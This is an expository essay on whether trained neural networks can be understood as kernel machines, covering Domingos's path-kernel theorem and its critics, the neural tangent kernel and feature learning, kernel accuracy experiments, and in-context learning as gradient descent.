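Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, put "kernel machines" in quotation marks when describing Domingos's result. The coefficients and constant of the machine in that result vary with the query, which can make it "much more complex than a typical kernel machine".

The complaint is substantive because almost any kernel can represent any function if the coefficients may depend on the query. Take a function f, a single training example x₁ and a Gaussian kernel, which is never zero, and set a₁(x) = f(x)/k(x, x₁). Then a₁(x)k(x, x₁) equals f(x) for every query, even if f has nothing to do with x₁. Domingos's derivation takes a similar step when it multiplies and divides by the path kernel. Courtois and colleagues find the resulting coefficients "difficult to interpret" and prefer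 to stop the derivation one line earlier, where the formula still shows how each example moved the output at each moment. On their reading, the network's rate of change during training is exactly a kernel machine.

For classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, the exact path kernel of Bell and colleagues answers the objection by using fixed coefficients and a fixed constant. Chen and colleagues instead deal with the constant by penalising the size of the last layer's weights. Under gradient flow, their penalty adds −f(x) to the rate at which the output changes, whatever the network's width. The untrained network's contribution to the output therefore decays as e⁻ᵗ, and less than 1% of it is left after five units of training time.

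Even with fixed coefficients, the standard theorems do not carry over. The leave-one-out bound for SVMs limits the error rate to the fraction of training examples that have nonzero coefficients. The exact path kernel gives every training example a nonzero coefficient, so the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Deleting an example would also change the path the weights take during training, and therefore the similarities between all the other examples.

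Domingos's theorem does not establish that the usual theory of kernel ridge regression applies to deep networks. That theory assumes a kernel fixed in advance and coefficients that minimise a squared error plus a penalty, and the theorem guarantees neither. Whether the theory applies depends on how much a real network's tangent kernel changes during training. The blog post *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) therefore overstates what the theorem shows when it argues that the theorem justifies kernel methods for analysing deep networks however much their internal representations change in training.

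### A kernel made of the network's own gradients

Bell and colleagues remark that because the exact path kernel's coefficients are so simple, the kernel represents nearly all the information the network uses. But the kernel is built from the network's own gradients, so someone who asks why the network treats two images as similar learns only that its gradients on them pointed in similar directions during training, not why they did.

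Courtois and colleagues observe that if a network's last layer is linear, its output is already a linear function of its gradient features. The output is W · P(x) + b, where P(x) is the vector of activations in the layer below. The derivative with respect to W is P(x) and the derivative with respect to b is 1, so the gradient features include both. Weighting P(x) by W, 1 by b and every other feature by zero gives the network's output.

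In one experiment, a small network learned to separate points on a circle from points in a smaller disc inside it. An SVM trained on the network's gradient features then classified every point correctly, with nearly the same boundary as the network. This perfect score was certain in advance, because the network had already classified every training point correctly and so its gradient features had to be linearly separable. The score is therefore no evidence that the kernel explains anything.

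The best reply is that people can study a kernel wherever it came from. Bell and colleagues found that similarity could increase as inputs moved away from the training data, which nobody could have seen from the formula. Courtois and colleagues studied a network that had to decide whether the central position of a 64-position input lay between two marked positions. Ordinary distance is a poor guide to the answer, because two inputs equally far from a third can have different labels. Courtois and colleagues mapped the gradient features in two dimensions with a method that ignores the labels. The network's gradients had come to reflect the rule, since the inputs formed three groups: both marks on the left, both on the right, or one on each side.

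In the kernel, the most similar pairs of inputs were those with exactly one marked position in common. Beyond that, the researchers found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network applied the rule to separate the classes. They tested the network on all 2,016 possible inputs and confirmed that it had learned the rule.

### Rules and memorised answers

A network trained on correct labels and a copy trained on shuffled labels both have a path kernel. Like the dual form, the path kernel therefore cannot by itself explain why only the first network generalises, and generalisation is what most people want explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make generalisation the central target of their account in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and note that models trained on randomised data may memorise without learning to generalise.

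A kernel machine can learn a general rule even though it predicts by comparing each query with stored examples, so it doesn't necessarily memorise in the everyday sense. Suppose we fit f(x) = wx to one example, with input 1 and target 2. In kernel form, the prediction is the coefficient 2 times the similarity 1·x, so the query 1,000 gets the answer 2,000. Similarity in a kernel machine need not mean closeness, and here it keeps growing as x moves above the stored input. If the true rule is doubling, the model is right at any distance from the data.

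Defenders of the theorem can accept all this and reply that it still narrows the question. If the two copies generalise differently, their kernels and training errors must differ in some relevant way, and researchers can look for that difference. Newton's second law likewise holds for every body but explains an orbit only once someone specifies the force. I think this is fair, but the explanation would then come from what researchers find out about the kernel rather than from the theorem itself.

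### Does the theorem rule out extrapolation?

Domingos expects networks to fail far from their training data. Courtois and colleagues examined this with an old problem from the debate over perceptrons, filling in a shape from its outline. A simple algorithm solves the problem. It scans each row from left to right, counts the outline pixels, and fills in wherever the count so far is odd. A deep enough network with suitable weights can carry out this algorithm.

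After training on 10,000 outlines, a U-Net (a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales) filled in shapes with a 99.8% overlap with the correct ones. Overlap here is the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. The network also filled in some tricky shapes it had not seen in training, but on a still more complex shape the overlap fell to 51%, so it had not learned the counting algorithm.

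To find out why, they simplified the problem to a single row of 128 pixels and designed a network around the algorithm. They calculated that a width of 2 is enough. At widths below 8, training found the solution only if it started very close to weights the researchers had worked out by hand. At widths of 8 or more, it succeeded without those starting weights. A network trained on rows with 10 outline pixels had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20. But after they enlarged one of the filters, training no longer converged at any width. With extra convolutions, it settled on an approximation whose error grew from about 10⁻³ on rows with 10 outline pixels to 10⁻² on rows with 20.

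Courtois and colleagues conclude that networks learn only by similarity, and that nothing guarantees perfect extrapolation. Their results support the second claim, but the first is harder to maintain because one of their own networks extrapolated almost perfectly. They also found that, in the task with the central position, networks trained by plain gradient descent with more than two marks lost accuracy outside the training set, and that switching to Adam fixed the problem. Guo and colleagues have since derived kernel formulas for both training methods, so having such a formula cannot explain the difference.

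No one traced the U-Net's failure to its kernel either. The researchers trained it with a method that their version of the theorem does not cover, and the kernel required too much computation. Domingos would expect the failure, but so would anyone who thought the network had learned a rough substitute for the rule. The theorem leaves open whether a given network can extrapolate, because that depends on which kernel training produces.

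### Many rewritings of the same network

Irie and colleagues call two systems equivalent if they give the same output for every input, however differently they compute it. By that standard, one network has many equivalents, and they concede that the dual form is not unique. Their 800-by-800 layer is equivalent to attention over 384,000 training inputs, but a standard matrix decomposition turns the same trained change in the weights into attention over at most 800 keys, none of which needs to resemble a training input. The outputs are the same whether we describe the layer as searching all its training inputs or as responding to a few hundred directions, so testing them cannot tell us which description to prefer. Irie and colleagues prefer the first because it connects a query to the training data. The training inputs did help produce the weights, but the layer does not look them up when it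 runs.

The tangent kernel has a similar ambiguity. The two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x computes 2.25x with the weights (1.5, 1.5) and also with (3, 0.75). For two inputs equal to 1, the tangent kernel is w₁² + w₂², which is 4.5 in the first case and about 9.56 in the second. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel need not be unique, because a network can have many equivalent settings of its weights. A kernel therefore depends on the particular weights or training run as well as the function, and two networks with different kernels can still compute the same function.

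Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from this kind of ambiguity. They define an interpretation as a description of the algorithm a network carries out on a task. Trivial interpretations always exist, such as one that treats the whole network as a single step or one that repeats its computation in full detail. They propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also measure how much an interpretation's implementations can differ from one another, which they call *interpretive compression*.

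Every network trained by gradient descent has a path kernel, so saying that a network has one explains almost nothing about how it computes. The complete path kernel of one training run, with all its values, would match almost no other network, but it is as complicated as the run itself. An informative account has to identify a property of the kernel that is simpler than the full kernel and that only some networks share.

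Sun and Toneva's test can compare two networks before anyone knows what algorithm either uses. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. The score is 1 if the network's own variants are the closer match half the time, and 0 if they always are.

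Researchers wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. The four algorithms that sort the numbers scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the two that count them. The test also worked on released language models that had to identify who receives an object in a sentence. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. The method requires researchers to know which parts are irrelevant to the task, but it shows that networks with nearly the same outputs can be told apart by their inner workings. Researchers could use a similar comparison to test a proposed kernel or regression account.

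### What an explanation has to add

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that, for any network and any input, one can write down every multiplication and addition that leads to the output. This trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is rarely a good explanation, because it is long and not expressed in terms of the features the network has learned. On their account, a good explanation uses regularities to compress what happens into something a person can understand and use to predict new cases. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the original.

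The path kernel looks much like a record of training. That record is accurate and complete, but it explains very little.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They call an explanation "mechanistic" only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities, follows the causes step by step and could turn out to be false.

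The path kernel meets some of these demands. The training gradients were real, and each helped move the weights. But a trained network classifies a new image without computing its similarity to any training image, so the kernel machine's steps do not match the network's. Evidence also cannot refute an exact identity, only claims that someone adds to it. For example, the digit experiment of Bell and colleagues contradicts Domingos's claim that ordinary learning rates are small enough. Linear attention meets the demands better, because the layer can compute its memory matrix as it processes the input, so the memory account can match the layer's steps.

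How much this counts against the path kernel depends on what one wants to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on its purpose, because guaranteeing safety requires more precision than roughly steering a model. A history of gradients may be enough to explain how the weights came about, but explaining how the network recognises a seven requires something else.

### Correspondences as tools

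Many researchers who use these correspondences can stay out of the dispute about what a network really is. They judge a correspondence by whether it yields methods that work, which they can test.

A good example is Chen and colleagues' result that, in the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the soft-margin loss behaves exactly like a soft-margin SVM with the neural tangent kernel. For a broad family of penalised losses, they also show that the outputs of a network of width m differ from the kernel machine's by an amount of order ln m/(λ√m), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The correspondence gives a bound on the error rate that is low enough to be informative, and a certificate of robustness, which guarantees that no change to an input below a certain size will alter its class. Existing verification methods give only trivial guarantees for infinitely wide networks. Chen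 and colleagues also found that networks equivalent to penalised kernel machines were more robust than those equivalent to ordinary kernel regression.

Rewriting a network in an equivalent form can also make a question answerable. Irie and colleagues ask how an image generator can draw a radish walking a dog, and which training images the result draws on. This cannot be determined from the final weights alone, but the dual form gives a number for how much each stored training input influences a layer's output. In this respect the dual form contains more information than the weights, so it does more than restate them. It also implies, and one can check, that training does not change a layer's output for a query orthogonal to all of that layer's training inputs. Irie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that practical uses of Domingos's broader theorem were still to be investigated.

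A successful test may have limited scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the space of inputs is too large for a purely behavioural account to cover, so any such account leaves cases out or averages over them. This makes it least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where people most need it. The certificate of Chen and colleagues applies to an infinitely wide network, so anyone relying on it for a real network has to bound the gap between the two.

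### Tests that both sides could accept

The two sides can disagree about what "explain" means and still agree on what evidence would make a correspondence worth believing. The evidence should at least show that the correspondence's conditions hold in the model under study, and that any construction it relies on appears in the trained weights, not just in some possible choice of weights. The narrower row-filling networks, for example, could represent a solution that training did not find without help.

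An account should also predict something that nobody used to build it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science to say that if an explanation keeps predicting a network's activations correctly, layer after layer, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were badly wrong. They suggest that the account of modular addition in terms of waves may pass this test. The capacity argument for linear attention also made such a prediction, which Schlag and colleagues confirmed in retrieval experiments.

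Finally, when someone changes the network or its training, the result should match what the account implies. Such a test can support one part of an account but not another. For example, Hu's experiments showed that a language model relied heavily on updating its fast weights but hardly at all on correcting old associations.

The path kernel formula divides each prediction among the training examples, but an example's share doesn't measure how the prediction would change without that example. Suppose f(x) = wx is trained on two copies of one example, with input 1 and target 2. Starting from zero, training ends at w = 2, and the formula assigns half of every prediction to each copy. This correctly describes the run, but retraining to convergence with only one copy still gives w = 2, so no prediction changes. Each share measures what an example contributed while the others were present. To find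 the effect of removing an example, one has to retrain the model or use a method that predicts the result of retraining.

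## Do trained networks stay close to a fixed kernel?

If a network's tangent kernel barely changes during training, one can compute it from the untrained network and use it to predict what the network will learn, how quickly, and how well it will do on new data. If the kernel changes a lot, kernel regression may still describe the trained network, but only with a kernel that training produced. An explanation of the network must then mostly explain how training produced that kernel.

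### The Gaussian-process limit

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ · x)

where φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a given input, the output is a sum of n independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normally distributed when n is large. The factor 1/√n keeps its variance from growing with the width. The outputs for several inputs are also jointly normal, and the covariance of any two is

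Σ(x, x′) = the average of φ(u · x) φ(u · x′) over random u

A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. In the 1990s, Radford Neal described how randomly initialized networks approach a Gaussian process as their width grows. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proves this for deep networks by repeating the argument one layer at a time.

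The covariance Σ is a kernel whose features are the activations of the hidden neurons. With ReLU and inputs of length 1, Σ is 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. Training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network gives kernel regression with Σ. The hidden weights keep their random initial values, so the features don't change during training.

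### The neural tangent kernel

Ordinary training changes the hidden weights too. The derivative of the output with respect to vᵢ is φ(uᵢ · x)/√n, and with respect to uᵢ it is vᵢφ′(uᵢ · x)x/√n. The tangent kernel is therefore

(1/n) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ · x) φ(uᵢ · x′) + (x · x′) (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(uᵢ · x) φ′(uᵢ · x′)

The first term comes from training the last layer and the second from training the hidden layer. Both are averages over n neurons, so they approach their expected values as n grows. Two very wide networks with different random weights therefore have the same tangent kernel, even though they compute different functions.

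Jacot and colleagues proved this for deep networks. They also proved that the kernel, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), stays the same throughout training in the limit.

The kernel stays nearly fixed because each neuron has so little influence on the output. The derivatives of the output with respect to a neuron's weights are of order 1/√n, where n is the width, and training moves those weights by a distance of the same order. At a width of 10,000, a typical neuron's activation changes by roughly a hundredth. The kernel is an average over these neurons, so it barely changes either. The output does change, because training shifts all n neurons in a useful direction. Each shift contributes about 1/n, so their total effect does not shrink with the width. In this regime, called *lazy training*, the network behaves like its own linear approximation around the starting weights.

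If the kernel is fixed, the course and result of training on the squared error can be worked out from the architecture and the data before training begins. Let K be the kernel's Gram matrix on the training inputs, divided by the number of examples. The error splits into separate patterns, the eigenvectors of K, and each shrinks with training time t as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern is almost constant across the digits, and the network should learn it about 42 times as fast as the second. After long training, the prediction averaged over random starting weights is that of kernel regression with a vanishing penalty.

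The proof assumes gradient flow, a smooth φ and a training time that does not grow with the width. In the paper's experiments with four-layer networks, the tangent kernel had visibly grown after 200 steps at a width of 500 but stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000.

### A scaling under which features change

The kernel of a very wide network can still change during training, depending on how the network and learning rate are scaled. Suppose we replace the factor 1/√n in a network of width n with 1/n and multiply the learning rate by n. The derivatives with respect to a neuron's hidden weights are now of order 1/n, but the larger learning rate compensates, so the weights move by an amount that does not depend on the width. This changes the activations and the kernel. The initial output is an average of n random terms with mean zero, so it approaches zero as n grows.

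In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) extend this idea to deep networks. They consider every way of scaling the starting weights, the multipliers and the learning rate by powers of the width. Under some scalings the activations or outputs diverge, and under others the network's function never changes. For the rest, they prove that in the infinite-width limit either the features change during training or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. They call this result the *Dynamical Dichotomy*. The proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, for a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to Adam and other adaptive methods. According to *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), the scaling that gives every layer as much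 feature learning as stability allows also works for transformers.

The default settings of the PyTorch library lead to the kernel limit as the network's width n grows. The learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable, and in the limit the features no longer change during training. Yang and Hu point out that this is consistent with the feature learning people see in finite networks with the same settings.

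*Transfer learning*, in which engineers train a network on one task and reuse its features for another, does not help in the kernel limit. In the simplest version, they discard the last layer and train a new one on the old features. The result depends only on the dot products between those features, which in the kernel limit are the same as in the untrained network, so the first round of training makes no difference. Yang and Hu prove that it also makes no difference if engineers train the whole network on the second task, provided they start with a new last layer.

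They tested this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but separated into cities and states in the feature-learning limit. Finite networks came closer to the feature-learning result as their width increased.

### A kernel that changes, worked by hand

The network f(x) = a(b · x) has a single linear hidden neuron. Its derivative with respect to a is b · x, and with respect to b it is ax, so the tangent kernel is

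(b · x)(b · x′) + a² x · x′

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and are *whitened*, meaning the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The target is 2√5 x₁, or about 4.47x₁.

Training starts from a = 1 and b = (0, 0), where the kernel is x · x′ and gives both coordinates the same weight. Since x₂ is no help in predicting the target, b grows only along the first coordinate. Gradient flow also keeps a² − ‖b‖² at its starting value of 1. Training therefore ends at b = (2, 0) and a² = 5, and the kernel has become

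4x₁x₁′ + 5(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) = 9x₁x₁′ + 5x₂x₂′

The weights on the two coordinates have gone from 1:1 to 9:5. Someone who saw only the final kernel could tell which coordinate the task depends on, whereas the starting kernel contains no information about the task. (When b starts at zero, the ratio in this network stays below 2:1, and each additional layer can raise that limit by one.)

If a starts at 10 instead, the same target requires b₁ to reach only about 0.45, and the kernel's weights on the coordinates go from 100:100 to about 100.4:100.2. The network learns the same function with almost no change in the balance of its kernel. A large starting scale therefore produces lazy training without a wide network, here with only three weights.

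### How quickly real kernels change

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how the tangent kernel of a ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, changed during training. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. To compare the kernel at two times, they computed a distance between the Gram matrices that is zero if one matrix is a multiple of the other. By this measure, the starting and final kernels in the worked example are about 0.04 apart. The ResNet's kernel changed very fast during the first two or three passes over the training data, then kept changing at a slower, steady speed, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

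Fort and colleagues also tested whether these changes helped. They trained the network normally at first, then switched to training only its linear approximation around the weights it had reached, which is equivalent to learning with the tangent kernel at that point. Switching after three or four passes gave at most a third of the error of the untrained network's kernel. Switching after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 passes gave about the same error as normal training throughout.

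They used the test error to decide when to stop the linear training, which makes every kernel in the comparison look better than it should. This includes the untrained network's kernel, so the bias is unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

Fort and colleagues found that, during the first few passes through the data, continuing normal training worked better than switching to the linear approximation, even at a very low learning rate. After that the advantage disappeared, and the network's current tangent kernel described slow training well. The path kernel includes these changes because it adds up the tangent kernels over the course of training, but the kernel of the untrained network leaves out the period when the most useful changes happen.

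The pattern was similar for a wider ResNet and a simple convolutional network. All of these networks are moderate-sized image classifiers, so the experiment does not show how fast a large language model's kernel changes.

### Accuracy with fixed and adaptive kernels

Fixed kernels have become much better at classifying images. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) lists six results for CIFAR-10, most of them from infinitely wide convolutional networks. Accuracy rose from 77.4% in 2018 to 91.2% in 2023. Researchers chose the architecture behind each kernel and how it pools information across an image, so people supplied part of the knowledge that a network would learn from data.

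Milsom and colleagues built an infinitely wide model in which the kernel can adapt at every layer, and it reached 92.7%. A penalty pulls each layer's kernel towards its value in the ordinary Gaussian-process limit. They varied the penalty to measure how much a fixed kernel lowers performance. With an infinitely strong penalty, which holds the kernels fixed, a medium-sized version of the model scored 53.7% on CIFAR-10 and 30.9% on CIFAR-100. With no penalty, it scored 89.8% and 65.9%.

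This comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by fixing the kernel, because other fixed kernels do far better than 53.7%. To save computation, the model replaces the training images with a few hundred learned summary points in each layer, and this approximation may reduce accuracy more for a fixed kernel than for an adaptive one. The six published results suggest a much smaller gap on CIFAR-10, though only after years of work on the kernels.

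On small datasets, a fixed kernel can beat a trained network. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection made up mostly of tables of measurements.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 79.4% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 81.8% |
| Fixed NTK | 82.7% |
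| Tangent kernel after training | 85.1% |

The tangent kernel taken after training does best, which agrees with the experiments of Fort and colleagues. But Schwab and colleagues report its best test accuracy over a grid of settings, while the other three figures come from an earlier study. Some of its 2.4-point lead over the fixed NTK may therefore come from choosing the settings on the test data.

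In both studies, a kernel computed from a trained network's gradients was about as accurate as the network or more accurate. Similar accuracy does not establish that the kernel and the network make the same individual predictions.

### The dispute over feature learning

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, used Yang and Hu's results to argue that the NTK and Gaussian-process limits leave out something essential, the learning of features. In a trained image network, for example, some neurons come to detect curves or cats. According to the post, if no neuron's function changes during training, a car detector would have to exist before training, which is very unlikely for anything so complex. The post also claimed that such models can't do transfer learning at all.

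The commenter johnswentworth accepted the mathematics but doubted this reading of it. Features in real networks are often combinations of many neurons' activations, and some combinations, possibly the useful ones, could change a lot even if each neuron barely changes. Fixed kernels also seemed to perform about as well as networks on the tasks people had tried. If these kernels learned no features, good performance would have nothing to do with features, and johnswentworth thought it more likely that people were misreading the theorem.

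The author conceded part of the first point. The output is a combination of activations, and it obviously changes. Jacot and colleagues also remark that the activations in a hidden layer change significantly as a group, though each one changes very little. But this does not make the features useful for a new task. At a width of 10,000, the activation vector has a length of order 100, and training changes it by a vector with a length of order 1. A new last layer depends on the dot products of the whole vectors, which such a small change hardly affects.

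The author also withdrew the claim that there is no transfer at all. If a kernel model keeps its old output layer, training on one task changes where it starts on the next. This helps if the two tasks are nearly the same. If both tasks involve eyes, for example, the eyes have to be related to the output in the same way in both. If the second task reverses the sign of every answer, the old training gives the model a worse starting point.

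The argument from performance is harder to dismiss. A fixed kernel gets 91.2% on CIFAR-10, so a model can classify small photographs quite well without learning features from them. The author expected the gap to widen on harder problems and suggested testing the NTK on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but knew of nobody who had done so, given the cost. Yang and Hu had already run the kind of transfer test that johnswentworth asked for. Their Word2Vec experiment reuses learned vectors for a new task, and the vectors from the kernel limit were close to random.

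Another commenter wondered whether a big enough random network might contain a car detector after all. Research on "lottery tickets" had found that some large random networks contain smaller networks that perform well even though their weights were never trained.

### Do weak optimisers explain the gap?

*Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) proves a version of this idea. An infinitely wide layer with suitable random weights contains every feature its neurons could learn. Training the hidden weights changes how common each kind of feature is, but changing the last layer's weights can have the same effect on the output. For example, if training would make one kind of neuron twice as common, doubling that kind's weight in the last layer gives the same output. Freezing the hidden layer therefore does not reduce what an infinitely wide network can represent.

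Sernau attributes at least part of the NTK's poor performance to the optimiser. The standard NTK models plain gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with Adam. Sernau derived a kernel machine for a slightly modified version of Adam and tested it in a six-layer transformer trained on web text. The experiment replaced the transformer's feedforward layers, which process each token separately, with one of several alternatives of the same width.

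The standard NTK did worse than an ordinary feedforward layer whose first weight matrix was frozen. Since the frozen layer can't learn features either, feature learning cannot explain the difference. The Adam-like kernel closely tracked the frozen layer across a wide range of widths. This is good evidence that comparisons between networks trained with Adam and kernels based on plain gradient descent partly reflect the difference in optimiser.

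The experiment does not show that feature learning is unimportant. Judging that requires comparing the kernel with the unfrozen layer. Sernau expects the Adam-like kernel to catch up with that layer at infinite width, but left this to future work. The experiment also replaced only the feedforward layers. *Tensor Programs IVb* finds that the tangent limit lacks feature learning even with adaptive methods such as Adam.

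The theorem also shows only that suitable output weights exist, and it does not address how many examples it takes to find them. In the worked example, the starting kernel x · x′ can already represent the target exactly, but it weights all coordinates equally. With 1,000 coordinates instead of two, learning with this kernel would take many examples to identify the one that matters.

### Training the kernel directly

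If the kernel after training is so good, one could train the kernel and ignore the network's output. Schwab and colleagues do this with an estimate of how well kernel ridge regression will perform on new data:

estimated error = (mean squared error on the training set) / (average share of a label left unfitted)²

The share left unfitted is the average diagonal entry of z(K + zI)⁻¹, where K is again the Gram matrix divided by the number of examples, z is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. A very flexible kernel leaves little of any label unfitted, so the formula multiplies its remaining training error by a large factor. For example, a kernel with a training error of 0.01 that leaves 20% unfitted has an estimated error of 0.01/0.2² = 0.25. A second kernel with a training error of 0.04 that leaves 80% unfitted has an estimated error of 0.04/0.8², or about 0.06. The second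 kernel should do better on new data, even though it fits the training data less closely.

Schwab and colleagues run gradient descent on a network's weights to minimise this estimate. The weights serve only to define the tangent kernel, which is then used in ridge regression to make predictions. In one test, the target depended on a single direction in a ten-dimensional space, and the models were trained on 1,000 examples. The directly trained kernel had the lowest error, followed by the tangent kernel of a normally trained network and then the network itself.

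On the 121 UCI datasets, direct training averaged 85.5%, compared with 85.1% for the kernel of a normally trained network. Another method for learning kernels scored 85.4%, so direct training performed about as well as the best alternatives. Direct training also needs much more computation as the training set grows. The largest dataset, with 130,000 examples, took 74 of the experiments' 321 GPU-hours.

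These results support the view that a good enough kernel can replace the network for prediction, at least on small problems, but not that the network had that kernel from the start. Schwab and colleagues describe their method as a form of feature learning.

### What a fixed kernel can and cannot explain

How well the NTK learns depends heavily on the kind of function. Nichani, Bai and Lee (2022) explain in *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* that no method can do better than the NTK, in the worst case, at learning dense polynomials, in which many of the possible terms matter. But the NTK needs far too many examples to learn sparse polynomials, which have only a few terms.

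Suppose an input has 100 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 possible products. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all coordinates alike, so it gives every such product the same weight and needs on the order of 161,700 examples to identify the right one. A network that learns features can concentrate its weights on the relevant coordinates, as the network trained by Morwani and colleagues did on sparse parity. On such tasks, the test error of an ordinary two-layer network can be ten thousand to a million times smaller than the NTK's. On smooth targets without high frequencies, the NTK does at least as well as the network.

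There is a similar contrast for functions built by repeating a simple step. Folding the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretching it back to its full length gives a function with one peak, which a layer of two ReLU units can compute. Ten such layers stacked together produce 512 peaks with only 20 hidden units. Because the NTK favours smooth functions, the number of examples it needs to learn such a target grows at least as fast as 4ᴸ, where L is the number of folds. Ten more folds multiply that lower bound by about a million. For the best possible method designed for targets that are small deep networks, the number grows only as a power of L, though gradient descent is not necessarily that method.

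A fixed kernel also restricts how a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism* proves that models with fixed features and a trained linear output can only add up values assigned to the parts of an input and to combinations of parts seen in training. Such a model can estimate the price of a blue square from the prices of other blue things and other squares, if colour and shape contribute separately. But it cannot infer that A goes with C from the facts that A goes with B and B goes with C.

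The NTK explains why a very wide network can reach zero training error even though its loss has a complicated shape, and which patterns the network learns first in the lazy regime. Outside that regime, a fixed kernel is most useful as a baseline, because its accuracy on a task can be reached without learned features. If the network does better with the same data and a comparable optimiser, the difference is a reasonable estimate of what its learned features contribute.

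## Do trained language models contain the constructions that theory allows?

A language model that reads a few film reviews labelled positive or negative can often label a new review correctly. One proposed explanation for such in-context learning is that the model runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Theorists have constructed weights that would make a transformer do this, which shows that such weights are possible but not that training produces them. Researchers can check what training produces by examining the weights of small transformers trained on regression problems and by testing language models trained on ordinary text. The small transformers often contain the construction or something close to it, but the evidence for language models is much weaker.

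### One gradient step in one attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give weights with which one linear attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on a regression. The prompt contains N examples, and each token holds an input xᵢ stacked on top of its target yᵢ. The layer improves an *implicit model*, a linear predictor W₀x whose starting weights W₀ form part of the value matrix. In block form, with a semicolon before each new row, the matrices are

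W_K = W_Q = [I, 0; 0, 0]

W_V = [0, 0; W₀, −I]

P = (η/N) I

As in the simpler construction that starts from zero, the key and query matrices keep only x. The value matrix puts the implicit model's error, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, in the y slot. P is the projection matrix, by which the layer multiplies its result before adding it to the token, and here it sets the step size. For a token with input x, the layer therefore changes the y slot to

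y + (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x) = y − ΔW x

where ΔW is exactly the change that one gradient step on half the mean squared error would make to W₀. The query token starts with −W₀x in its y slot and supplies no key or value of its own. It ends with −(W₀ + ΔW)x, and reversing the sign gives the prediction of the updated model.

Suppose x and y are single numbers and the two examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule y = 2x. Let W₀ = 1 and η = 0.2, so η/N = 0.1. The query is x = 3, so the query token is (3, −3) and its query vector is (3, 0).

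| Example | Key | Value | Key · query | Value's y slot × (key · query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 3 | −3 |
| (2, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 6 | −12 |

The last column sums to −15, and multiplying by 0.1 gives −1.5. The query token becomes (3, −4.5), so the prediction is 4.5. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, since it changes the weight from 1 to 1.5, and 1.5·3 = 4.5.

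The layer also updates the examples, lowering their targets from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3, which lets a stack of layers do gradient descent by changing the data instead of the weights. A second layer with the same matrices then computes errors of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 3 = −1, which are the errors of the improved model 1.5x on the original data. It moves the prediction to 5.25, and further layers would bring it closer to the correct 6.

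### Transformers trained on regression prompts

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. They drew a new linear rule for every problem so that the layer could not memorise answers. The trained layer had the same loss as the constructed layer with the best learning rate, and its predictions depended on the query in almost the same way.

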